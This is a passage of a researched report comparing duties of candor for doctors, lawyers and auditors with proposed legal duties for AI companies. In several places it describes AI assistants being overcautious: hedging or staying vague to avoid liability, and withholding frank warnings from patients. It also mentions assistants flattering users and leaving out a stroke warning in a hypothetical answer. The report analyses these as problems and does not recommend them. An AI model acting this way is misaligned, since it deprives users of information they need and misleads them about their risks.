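In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans hospitalized with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that had passed laws directly reducing malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. That suggests doctors had been providing care that protected them from lawsuits without helping patients.

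The result may not apply to medicine as a whole. When the Congressional Budget Office (2004) used similar methods on a broader range of illnesses, it found no evidence that limits on liability reduced spending.

In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied a case that came closer to removing liability altogether. American service members treated at military hospitals couldn't sue for malpractice, but their spouses and children could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, more service members had to use civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

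When a military spouse wins a malpractice case, the government pays instead of the doctor. Liability may therefore affect civilian doctors more, though the study can't show how much more.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. In a companion study of childbirth, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found signs that immunity from lawsuits led obstetricians to perform more cesareans.

An effect of around 5% is modest, and it concerns spending rather than what doctors tell patients. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan to protect herself usually ends up with more to tell the patient, whereas hedging leaves the patient with less. Doctors have good reason to prefer the scan, because missing something is a common reason they are sued. Saber Tehrani and colleagues (2013) examined about 350,000 malpractice payments made for American doctors and other practitioners over 25 years, and diagnostic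 errors were the largest category, at 28.6%. For the woman with the sore calf, malpractice law encourages her doctor to mention a possible clot and check for it.

### Does it change what they say?

Liability seems most likely to discourage candor when a doctor has to admit a mistake. In *Choosing Your Words Carefully* (2006), Thomas Gallagher and colleagues gave 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada a description of a harmful error and asked what they would tell the patient. Of these doctors, 56% would mention the bad outcome but not that an error had caused it. When the patient would probably notice the error anyway, 51% would explicitly admit it, compared with 32% when it was less apparent.

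Canadian doctors face much less risk of a lawsuit, so they should be far more open if the law is the main obstacle. In a companion paper, the researchers found that doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to disclosure. Shame and medical culture may matter more than the courts. These were survey answers, though, and doctors could say something different to an injured patient.

Most American states have tried to make admissions easier by passing apology laws, which prevent a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so they don't cover admissions that would tell the patient what went wrong. A doctor can safely say "I'm sorry this happened", but if she adds "because I cut the wrong artery", a jury may still hear about it.

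Studies disagree about whether apology laws reduce malpractice costs. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) compared states before and after they passed such laws, and found that cases ended sooner and payments fell most when the injuries were severe. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used an insurer's records of claims against 90% of the doctors in one specialty over eight years. It reported that the laws made little difference for doctors who performed surgery, but that those who didn't became more likely to be sued and their average payments rose.

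One explanation is that patients often know when an operation has gone wrong, but learn about a missed diagnosis only if the doctor tells them. If so, the laws failed to reduce lawsuits partly because they made doctors more candid. The researchers couldn't check this because they measured claims and payments, not apologies.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system went beyond apologizing and began to investigate mistakes, tell patients about them and offer compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not have caused the decline. Still, the health system admitted its mistakes for years without a rise in the rate of lawsuits.

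### Where the duties hold and where they fail

Lawyers and doctors can be candid partly because they know whom they are advising. A doctor needs that knowledge to apply the part of the *Montgomery* test that depends on the particular patient. A lawyer can find out that a tenant has a sister with a spare room, which may matter more to the tenant's decision than anything in the lease.

Both professions also require loyalty, but their conflict-of-interest rules do not remove ordinary financial temptations. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to play down its risks, and a lawyer who bills by the hour earns less if he tells the client to give up.

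Licensing fills a gap in malpractice law, because a state bar could discipline a lawyer for telling a client only what she wanted to hear, even if her case turned out well. But the client would first have to complain, and she may not know there was bad news if the lawyer never told her. The ABA also says that breaking one of its rules shouldn't by itself give the client a right to sue.

Insurance makes liability easier to bear. Insurers mostly set doctors' premiums by specialty and location, so a doctor can give a firm opinion without worrying that one honest mistake will ruin her. But most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so a client with a full right to sue may find that her lawyer can't pay.

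Few injured people sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim, well below the 5% in the lease example.

The duty to inform can have little effect on what doctors tell patients. In *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (1999), published 27 years after *Canterbury*, Braddock and colleagues analyzed recordings of 1,057 ordinary appointments with American doctors, containing 3,552 medical decisions. They set a lower standard for simple decisions, such as ordering a routine blood test, than for complex ones, such as surgery. Only 9% of the decisions met the standard set for them, and almost none of the complex ones did.

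Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a case heading to trial and how confident they were of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident on average, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. A lawyer who sincerely overestimates a client's chances has not breached a duty of candor, but the client gets the same bad forecast she would have gotten from a lawyer who flattered her.

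Doctors don't always tell patients what they believe. Elizabeth Lamont and Nicholas Christakis (2001) asked doctors how long 326 patients with terminal cancer were likely to live, and what they would say if the patient wanted to know. The doctors would give their honest estimate to 37% of the patients, no estimate to 23%, and a different estimate, usually a longer one, to 40%. This is probably because it is hard to tell someone that she has three months to live. Fear of a lawsuit is an unlikely explanation, since a family has little reason to sue over an honest forecast.

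## What makes an auditor report bad news?

An auditor checks a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors and lenders use that opinion to decide whether to trust the company with their money. Unlike patients, who pay for a doctor's advice themselves or through an insurer, they don't pay for the audit. The company does, and it can hire another firm next year. It nearly always wants to hear that its accounts are fine, so an auditor has a more direct reason to agree with the client than an AI assistant has to flatter its user. Auditors still publish bad news about the companies that pay them, partly because they face legal risk if they stay silent.

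### Four opinions with fixed meanings

An auditor of an American public company can give one of four opinions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, sets out the conditions for each in *AS 3101* and *AS 3105*. An error is material if its size or nature would matter to someone using the accounts.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | When the auditor gives it |
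|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | The auditor did a full audit and found nothing materially wrong |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | There is a material error or a gap in the evidence, but not one that undermines the accounts as a whole |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | The accounts as a whole are misstated |
| Disclaimer of opinion | None | The auditor couldn't do enough work to form an opinion |

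Suppose a furniture chain leaves the leases on its stores off its balance sheet. If its auditor gives a qualified opinion, she must use the word "except" or "exception". She may not write that the accounts are fair "subject to" the treatment of leases, because the PCAOB considers that phrase "not clear or forceful enough". She must also give all her substantive reasons for the qualification and, where practicable, the effect on the figures, so that an investor can add the missing debt.

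An auditor's disclaimer of opinion replaces her opinion, whereas the notice on ChatGPT's screen accompanies its answers. The auditor must also explain why she has no opinion, for example because the company never counted its stock. She can't use a disclaimer to avoid reporting material errors she has found, which require a qualified or adverse opinion. If the company itself stops her from making an important check, she should ordinarily disclaim, so it can't get a milder opinion by hiding its records.

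The standard also distinguishes missing evidence from uncertainty about the future. Nobody can be sure how a lawsuit against the chain will end, but the auditor ordinarily still gives an unqualified opinion if the evidence supports management's analysis of the lawsuit and the accounts describe it properly.

Audit reports use mostly standard wording, but the wording is still informative because an auditor may use each of the four forms only when its conditions apply. Investors rarely see a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept a public company's annual accounts with one. The company usually corrects its accounts before the auditor signs. Auditors therefore give much of their bad news in private, backed by the threat of an opinion the company can't use.

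### Weakening the client's hold

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. A partner who challenged Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding much of its debt, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars audit firms from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and valuing assets. This leaves a firm with less income to lose by upsetting a client, and it keeps auditors from checking their own firm's work. Firms can still sell tax services if the client's audit committee approves them. That committee, made up of directors independent of management, also hires and oversees the auditor, so the executives whose figures are under review don't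 formally control the auditor's job.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires both the partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it to hand the work to someone else after five years. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon inherit her files has a reason not to leave anything embarrassing in them. But the act doesn't require the company to change audit firms, so her successor works for the same firm and also wants to keep the client.

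Independence rules also forbid auditors to own shares in a client or charge a fee that depends on what they find. Auditing standards require professional skepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and testing the evidence. If the furniture chain says a hotel owes it $5 million, the auditor should usually ask the hotel to confirm the debt.

Finally, the act created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least once every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. Its staff examine parts of selected audits and the firm's system of quality control, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026). Even with all these safeguards, the company being audited still pays the auditor.

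### Will the company survive the year?

An auditor must add a going-concern warning to her report if she has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for a reasonable period, up to a year from the date of the accounts. The warning is separate from her opinion on the accounts, so a company that describes its finances accurately but is nearly broke gets both an unqualified opinion and a warning.

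Executives dislike an auditor's warning that their company may fail. The warning may lead investors to sell and lenders to refuse to renew a loan, which could cause the failure the auditor was worried about. That gives the executives a respectable argument for asking her to keep quiet.

An auditor can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, in which she warns and the company survives, and a missed failure, in which she doesn't warn and the company fails. To see how they trade off, consider an invented example in which 50 of 1,000 struggling companies will fail within a year.

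| | Warnings | Failures with a warning | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant auditors | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Readier auditors | 250 | 40 | 210 | 10 |

The auditors who are readier to report bad news catch 15 more failures but raise 135 more false alarms, or nine for each extra failure caught. Their approach is better only if missing a failure does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

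"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name, though. Of the companies flagged by the auditors who warned more readily, 16% failed, compared with 5% of the whole group. A 16% chance of failure within a year may well justify substantial doubt, so a company's survival doesn't prove that the warning was a mistake.

### Do auditors warn more when investors can sue them?

Liability for wrong answers gives an AI company a reason to have its assistant say less. The threat of lawsuits should have nearly the opposite effect on the auditor of a struggling company, making her more willing to warn investors. If the company fails without a warning, investors will ask why she said nothing, and they have lawyers who look for such cases.

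The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 allows a test of whether liability affects what auditors report. It "significantly" reduced auditors' exposure, according to *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006). The act made class actions harder to bring and limited most auditors to paying for their own share of the blame. Suppose investors lose $100 million in a bankrupt company and a jury finds the auditor 10% responsible. Before the act, the auditor could have owed the whole amount. Afterward, it would usually owe closer to $10 million, unless it had knowingly broken the law.

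Geiger and K. Raghunandan studied 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998, and Geiger (2001) summarizes the results in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*. After allowing for differences such as size and financial stress, they found that auditors were less likely to have warned about these companies after the act than before it. The act lowered auditors' risk of paying damages, but it also wrote their duty to evaluate a company's survival into federal law. Auditors apparently responded more to the lower risk than to the duty's new status.

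The study has two weaknesses. The act applied to the whole country at once, so something else that changed in the mid-1990s could explain the drop. The sample also included only companies that went bankrupt, so it could show missed failures but not false alarms, and auditors may have issued fewer of those too.

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* deals better with the first problem, because it compares states. Auditors were more likely to warn about distressed clients in states where they faced more liability. California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply limited the right of outsiders, such as investors and lenders, to sue auditors for negligence. Warnings about companies in those two states then fell significantly relative to warnings about companies elsewhere.

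Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation*, asked whether a warning protects the auditor from lawsuits. The companies most likely to collapse attract both warnings and lawsuits, so a simple comparison could make warnings appear to cause lawsuits even if they prevented some. Kaplan and Williams therefore used two linked equations, one for how the risk of a lawsuit affects the decision to warn and one for how a warning affects the chance of being sued.

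*Breaking bad news may deter suits* (W. P. Carey Magazine, 2013) describes a study that began with 1,211 companies involved in securities class actions between 1986 and 2009, then narrowed them to 147 that were in financial distress and used a major audit firm. Auditors had issued warnings in about a third of the lawsuits over troubled companies. The study found that auditors warned more when the risk of a lawsuit was higher, and that those who warned were less likely to be sued. Among the 127 lawsuits with known outcomes, auditors who had warned were also less likely to pay a settlement above $2 million. The effect on dismissals and smaller settlements was less clear, perhaps because some firms pay small amounts to settle weak cases.

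These results depend on how well the equations separate cause from effect, but they fit the evidence from the states. Together, the studies are good evidence that liability for an omission can make an adviser more forthcoming. They don't show that the additional warnings were worth having. In the invented example, a stricter law might only have made reluctant auditors more willing to issue warnings.

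Omissions are also unusually easy to spot in auditing, because a bankruptcy is public and anyone can look up whether the last audit report contained a warning. When an AI assistant fails to tell a woman with a sore calf about blood clots, she is often the only person who has seen the answer.

### Does disclosing a hard call protect the auditor?

A going-concern warning is all or nothing, so it can't convey that the decision was close. In 2017 the PCAOB adopted a rule, described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017), that allows finer distinctions. Auditors of most public companies must now describe any "critical audit matters", which are important parts of the accounts that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgment. They must explain why each one was hard and how they dealt with it.

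Before the rule took effect, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed practicing attorneys, financial analysts and investors mock audit reports with and without disclosures of critical audit matters. Readers took the word "critical" as a warning, according to *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016). If jurors do the same, a disclosure could protect an auditor who turns out to be wrong, but it could also hurt her by proving that she knew where the risk was.

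Joel Owens and his colleagues tested this in two experiments with mock jurors, which Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes. In each case, the auditor gave no going-concern warning and the company failed. Something similar happened at the retailer Sears. Its management disclosed substantial doubt about its future, its auditor Deloitte issued a standard unqualified opinion, and Sears later went bankrupt. (An auditor can consistently do this if she finds management's rescue plan convincing.)

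The jurors blamed the auditor more when management had disclosed its own doubts, and less when the audit report included a critical audit matter about the company's survival. More surprisingly, when management had not disclosed doubts, the jurors blamed the auditor more if the accounting rules gave management greater responsibility for disclosing them.

Other experiments suggest that disclosure gives auditors only limited protection. *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (Brasel and colleagues, 2016) found that disclosure helped auditors only when the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) found that disclosure could make jurors harsher when the accounting rules were precise.

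In all these experiments, people read a short summary and gave an opinion, but real lawsuits against auditors seldom reach a jury. Jurors also know what happened after the audit. Brown, Majors and Peecher (2020) point out in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment* that earlier research found jurors judge audit firms too harshly when fraud emerges after a clean opinion. A warning written in advance may help partly by reminding jurors that the outcome was uncertain at the time.

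Still, the disclosure tested in the survival experiments would help investors too. It would tell them that the auditor had seriously considered whether the furniture chain would last the year, and why she decided it probably would. The danger is that auditors will list every difficult matter to be safe, but they would have to explain each one, which takes more work than adding a standard sentence.

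### Forecasts and "meaningful" cautions

The 1995 act also contains a safe harbor for companies that publish forecasts. Investors can't recover damages in a private securities lawsuit over a wrong forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and included "meaningful" cautionary statements. These must identify important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast, but they don't have to include the factor that made it wrong.

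Suppose the furniture chain predicts that sales will grow by 10% and warns only that results may differ because of economic conditions. That warning would fit any company in any year. The chain would do much better to say that its largest supplier's contract ends in March and that it has no replacement. Courts refuse to treat such a generic warning as meaningful because investors can't use it to judge the forecast. If boilerplate were enough, every company could copy the same paragraph and the condition would have no effect.

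In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), investors sued a medical products company that had missed its forecasts. They alleged that the company kept repeating the same cautions while several parts of its business ran into trouble. A federal appeals court let the case continue because it couldn't yet tell whether Baxter had disclosed the main risks it saw. Baxter's failure to update its cautions as the risks changed also counted against it. In *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), another appeals court held that a company can't rely on a warning that something might go wrong if it already has.

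The rule has two large gaps. A company with useless warnings still wins unless investors can prove that it actually knew the forecast was false. American Express won *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) for essentially that reason, though the court thought its warning about losses on risky bonds was too vague. And because courts usually treat either protection as enough on its own, a company with good warnings can win even if its executives privately disbelieved the forecast.

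The safe harbor also excludes forecasts in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, so a company can't use it to protect the accounts its auditor checks.

### How well do auditors do their work?

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. In 2025 its staff inspected parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The rates come from Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

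| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms (the Big Four) | 20% | 8% |
| All six US firms in global networks | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

The PCAOB's (2026) report on Deloitte notes that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, cautions that inspection findings aren't meant to assess a firm comprehensively. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* explains that the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so deficiency rates don't describe audits in general.

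George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he notes that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. He puts the odds that chance caused the last drop at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four had continued their earlier trend, their combined rate for 2025 would have been 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced nearly all of its board. Firms can privately challenge draft findings, and Kramer suspects that some succeeded, though he admits he is speculating.

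Some of the improvement is probably real. The Big Four's rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% before the board changed, and it was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Small firms with little political influence also did better in 2025, which is evidence against the PCAOB favoring only the largest firms, but it may have become more lenient with everyone. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

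Inspection results are worse elsewhere. PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). An international group of audit regulators found in its 2025 survey that problems in inspected audits of listed companies had risen slightly, continuing a trend that began in 2022 (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

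Inspectors mostly catch auditors who were more confident than their evidence justified. The deficiency rates they report don't show how often an auditor had good reason to doubt that a company would survive but let the client talk her out of saying so. To estimate that, researchers have to go back through past bankruptcies, as Geiger and Raghunandan did, but they still can't see what the auditor believed.

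## Which professional duties could be placed on AI companies?

Courts and regulators can punish lawyers, doctors and auditors for leaving out something important. No law clearly places such a duty on AI companies, but scholars and legislators have proposed several new duties for them. Most proposals deal with false statements or dangerous products, so they may not cover an answer whose only fault is a missing warning.

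Suppose a man takes a blood thinner because his irregular heartbeat could cause a stroke. He tells an assistant that he is sick of the bruises and is stopping the drug tonight without seeing his doctor. Then he asks how to get rid of the leftover pills. The assistant correctly replies that many pharmacies take back unwanted medicine, but it doesn't tell him that stopping could lead to a stroke.

### A duty to tell the truth

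*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) finds few duties to tell the truth in EU law, most of which apply only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. Some professions, such as law, medicine and accounting, have standards that may require truthfulness, but the engineers who build AI models have no comparable standards.

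"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a legal duty to minimize "careless speech", its term for plausible, confident answers that contain errors, misleading references or bias. Companies would have to draw on varied sources instead of whatever appears most often in the training data. They would also have to report on how they do this and involve the public, and no single body would decide what is true.

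A German case offers a partial precedent. The chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for him, although the suggestions reflected other people's searches. Google didn't have to check suggestions in advance, but once it knew about a false one, it had to act and prevent similar ones. An AI company could owe a similar duty to fix errors that people report. This duty wouldn't help the man with the blood thinner, because he doesn't know there is an error to report.

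The strongest objection to the proposal is that the duty would be hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the harms of careless speech are gradual and hard to measure. A slightly worse-informed public gives nobody an easy basis for a lawsuit, unlike an injury to a patient. A regulator would therefore have to enforce the duty and would need some way to decide which answers were careless.

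The requirement for varied sources could also encourage hedging. An honest answer to a disputed historical question may well present several views. But presenting several views to the man with the blood thinner would weaken a warning that the evidence clearly supports.

### Truthfulness standards and outside checkers

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests a narrower rule that would be easier to check. AI systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. A certifier would test a system before release, and an adjudicator would judge statements that people challenged afterward. The standard could rise as models improved.

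An adjudicator wouldn't need proof that anyone intended to deceive or that the statement hurt anyone. That makes a case much cheaper than a lawsuit, in which the man's family would have to show that stopping the drug caused his stroke. The rule also covers overconfidence, so a statement that is more likely true than false could still break it if it sounded too certain.

Evans and colleagues chose to test whether an AI system's statements are true rather than whether the system believes them. It is hard to establish what a model believes, and a company that had to prove only that its model was sincere might end up with one that believed convenient falsehoods.

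They worry most that political interests could capture the adjudicators and use them for censorship or propaganda. For candor, the more immediate problem is that the rule almost never requires a system to volunteer information, so the answer about the pharmacy would pass. They also describe a broader ideal under which a system wouldn't mislead people with true statements, but consider it too vague for a first standard.

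One of their ideas could partly fill this gap. A user can ask a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its last answer misleading. The man is unlikely to ask, because he has no reason to be suspicious. But an outside checker could ask the assistant that question after each of several thousand sample answers, then look closely at the ones it flagged as misleading.

### A duty of loyalty

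The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that digital companies owe duties to the people whose data they collect, much as doctors and lawyers do to the people who confide in them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from designing products against the interests of users who trust them. These proposals were mainly about privacy, but newer work applies the same reasoning to advice.

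In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers take on fiduciary duties when they build an assistant that appears to act for the user and invites reliance. Developers would owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candor. A denial in the terms of service wouldn't necessarily cancel those duties, and a company could breach them without hurting anyone. Lange thinks the duties would normally arise when someone has used a general-purpose assistant for months and trusted it with personal details, but they might not arise from a stranger's single question about leftover pills.

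Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that companies owe users a duty of loyalty when they design a chatbot to behave like a human adviser. If a platform had taken money from payday lenders, its assistant would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. The assistant would also have to challenge users when they were mistaken, even if they enjoyed the conversation less. Erickson responds to the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the companies behind it can.

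A duty of loyalty could also cover some hedging that a truthfulness rule would miss. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favor certain sellers, even when they charge more. A company that told its assistant to be vague with tenants about their leases purely to avoid lawsuits would likewise be putting its own interests ahead of the tenants'. It would be hard to prove why the company gave the instruction, since the same wording could reflect honest doubt about the model's reliability.

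*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited, although they often fail to serve their users. So for now, the more pressing conflict is between the user and the company. Lange argues that a developer has such a conflict whenever it trains an assistant to increase engagement or satisfaction, and that it must remove the conflict, neutralize it or stop the activity.

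Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the strongest objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, and that a company that profits from keeping people online will struggle to be loyal to those people. Erickson points out that law firms and medical offices could also have called such duties impractical, yet they manage to fulfill them. That only partly answers the objection. Most American states bar nonlawyers from owning law firms, largely to protect lawyers' independence, whereas AI companies have outside investors who expect a return.

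### Investment advice from software

American law already places a fiduciary duty on some companies whose advice comes from software. A robo-adviser is an investment firm that asks clients about their age, goals and tolerance for risk, then uses an algorithm to choose a portfolio. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, it owes its clients the same duties of care and loyalty as a firm with human advisers. The firm registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, so nobody has to decide whether an algorithm can hold a license.

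In 2017 the SEC's staff advised these firms to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information to support the advice, and suggested alerting clients whose answers seem inconsistent. An assistant under a similar duty would have reason to ask the man why he takes the blood thinner before discussing the pills.

The duty also covers omissions. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over their robo-adviser, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Schwab had advertised the service as free of advisory fees. According to the SEC, it kept part of clients' money in cash and didn't tell them that, by its own analysis, this would earn them less under most market conditions. Schwab's bank made money by lending out that cash.

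Investment advisers can't easily escape these duties through their contracts. The SEC said in 2019 that a clause is rarely, if ever, acceptable if it suggests to ordinary clients that they have given up rights they can't legally waive. In 2023 it found such clauses in the client agreements of Titan, an app-based investment firm. Titan paid more than $1 million over these and other violations, chiefly misleading advertising. In 2024 the SEC fined the adviser ClearPath Capital Partners $65,000 over similar clauses, even though some of them included a statement that clients kept any rights they couldn't waive.

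AI companies use much the same wording to limit damages as far as the law allows. If the SEC's approach applied to them, they might have to remove the limit or explain clearly which claims it doesn't cover.

The precedent has limits because robo-advisers work in a simpler setting than AI assistants. They answer a narrow set of questions for clients who have signed up, completed a form and usually agreed to pay, whereas an assistant may get a single message on any subject with no information about the sender. Even in that simpler setting, Schwab's misleading statements continued for more than three years.

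### Two bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. The sponsors presented it as a way to hold companies accountable while letting them innovate, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Injured people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking a specific promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last claim wouldn't require proof of carelessness.

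Several provisions matter for advice:

- The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, which the EU's new product liability rules leave out. The tenant who lost $10,000 because her assistant misread her lease could therefore sue.
- "Design" includes training data, fine-tuning and unexpected behaviors, so a habit of flattering users could count as a defect even if nobody intended it.
- Companies couldn't enforce terms that waive users' rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. That would threaten both the $100 limits on damages and the clauses that send disputes to arbitration.

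The man's family might have a claim if he had a stroke. They would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as an assistant that warns people who say they are stopping a drug, would have reduced the risk. The provision on warnings would probably help them less, because it concerns the risks of using the AI product. OpenAI could argue that its notice about mistakes was enough.

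The bill's main weakness for candor is that it would make wrong answers more expensive for companies, while families would still have to prove what a missing warning would have changed. In the lease example, if the bill raised the share of harmful errors that lead to a payment from 5% to 20%, the average cost to the company of a direct answer would rise from $25 to $100, while a vague answer would still cost almost nothing.

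The bill also faces free-speech objections. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that juries shouldn't decide whether a work portrays suicide too favorably, and gives *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, replies that a chatbot's output is statistical correlation and doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts. Volokh's argument is stronger for fiction than for a reply to someone about to stop his medication.

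Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that June. It would create a safe harbor for developers whose products licensed professionals use in serving clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and tell professionals about its known limitations and failures. The safe harbor would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

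The developer would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including its system prompt and its guidance to human raters. It could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. Researchers could then check whether a company tells raters to reward caution about medicine, which outsiders generally can't do now.

The RISE Act wouldn't apply to the man with the blood thinner, because he asked the assistant himself. If his pharmacist had asked it and the answer had left out the stroke risk, the developer could be immune, since the bill counts material omissions as errors. The pharmacist would remain responsible. Senator Lummis stresses in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that professionals must verify what an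 AI tells them and stand behind their own advice.

That division of responsibility makes sense if professionals can spot the model's mistakes. A pharmacist may easily notice a missing stroke warning but be unable to detect a subtler error. The larger problem for candor is that the bill gives developers a new reason to let assistants speak frankly to professionals but no similar reason with patients, so it could widen the gap Gringras found in IatroBench.

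On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both bills as "introduced," meaning neither had passed either chamber. The RISE Act's intended start date, December 1, 2025, had already gone by.

In September, US Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Such a law might help people like the relatives of Suzanne Adams, who never agreed to a chatbot's terms.

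The Senior Chatbot Protection Act comes closer to regulating the answer itself. According to Steptoe, it would require chatbots to detect when someone wants guidance on a high-stakes decision and then provide certain disclosures. The bill was also still at the introduction stage in August. A disclosure that named the stroke risk would help the man, but a standard paragraph about consulting professionals would only suggest something he has already decided not to do.

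### One message under three professional duties

The professional duties go further than most of these proposals because they can require an adviser to volunteer bad news. The table applies simplified versions of the duties to the man's message.

| | Lawyer-like duty | Doctor-like duty | Auditor-like duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the answer contain? | A frank warning about stroke, although he asked only about the pills | The stroke risk and reasonable alternatives, in words he can follow | A conclusion with a fixed meaning, such as "I advise against this" or "I can't judge this", with reasons |
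| Who would owe the duty? | The company that controls the assistant's behavior | The company that offers the assistant for health questions | The company, with an outside firm checking its answers |
| What would prove a breach? | A transcript in which he states his plan and gets no clear warning | A transcript and medical evidence that the missing risk was important | Tests in which the conclusion is milder than the evidence supports |
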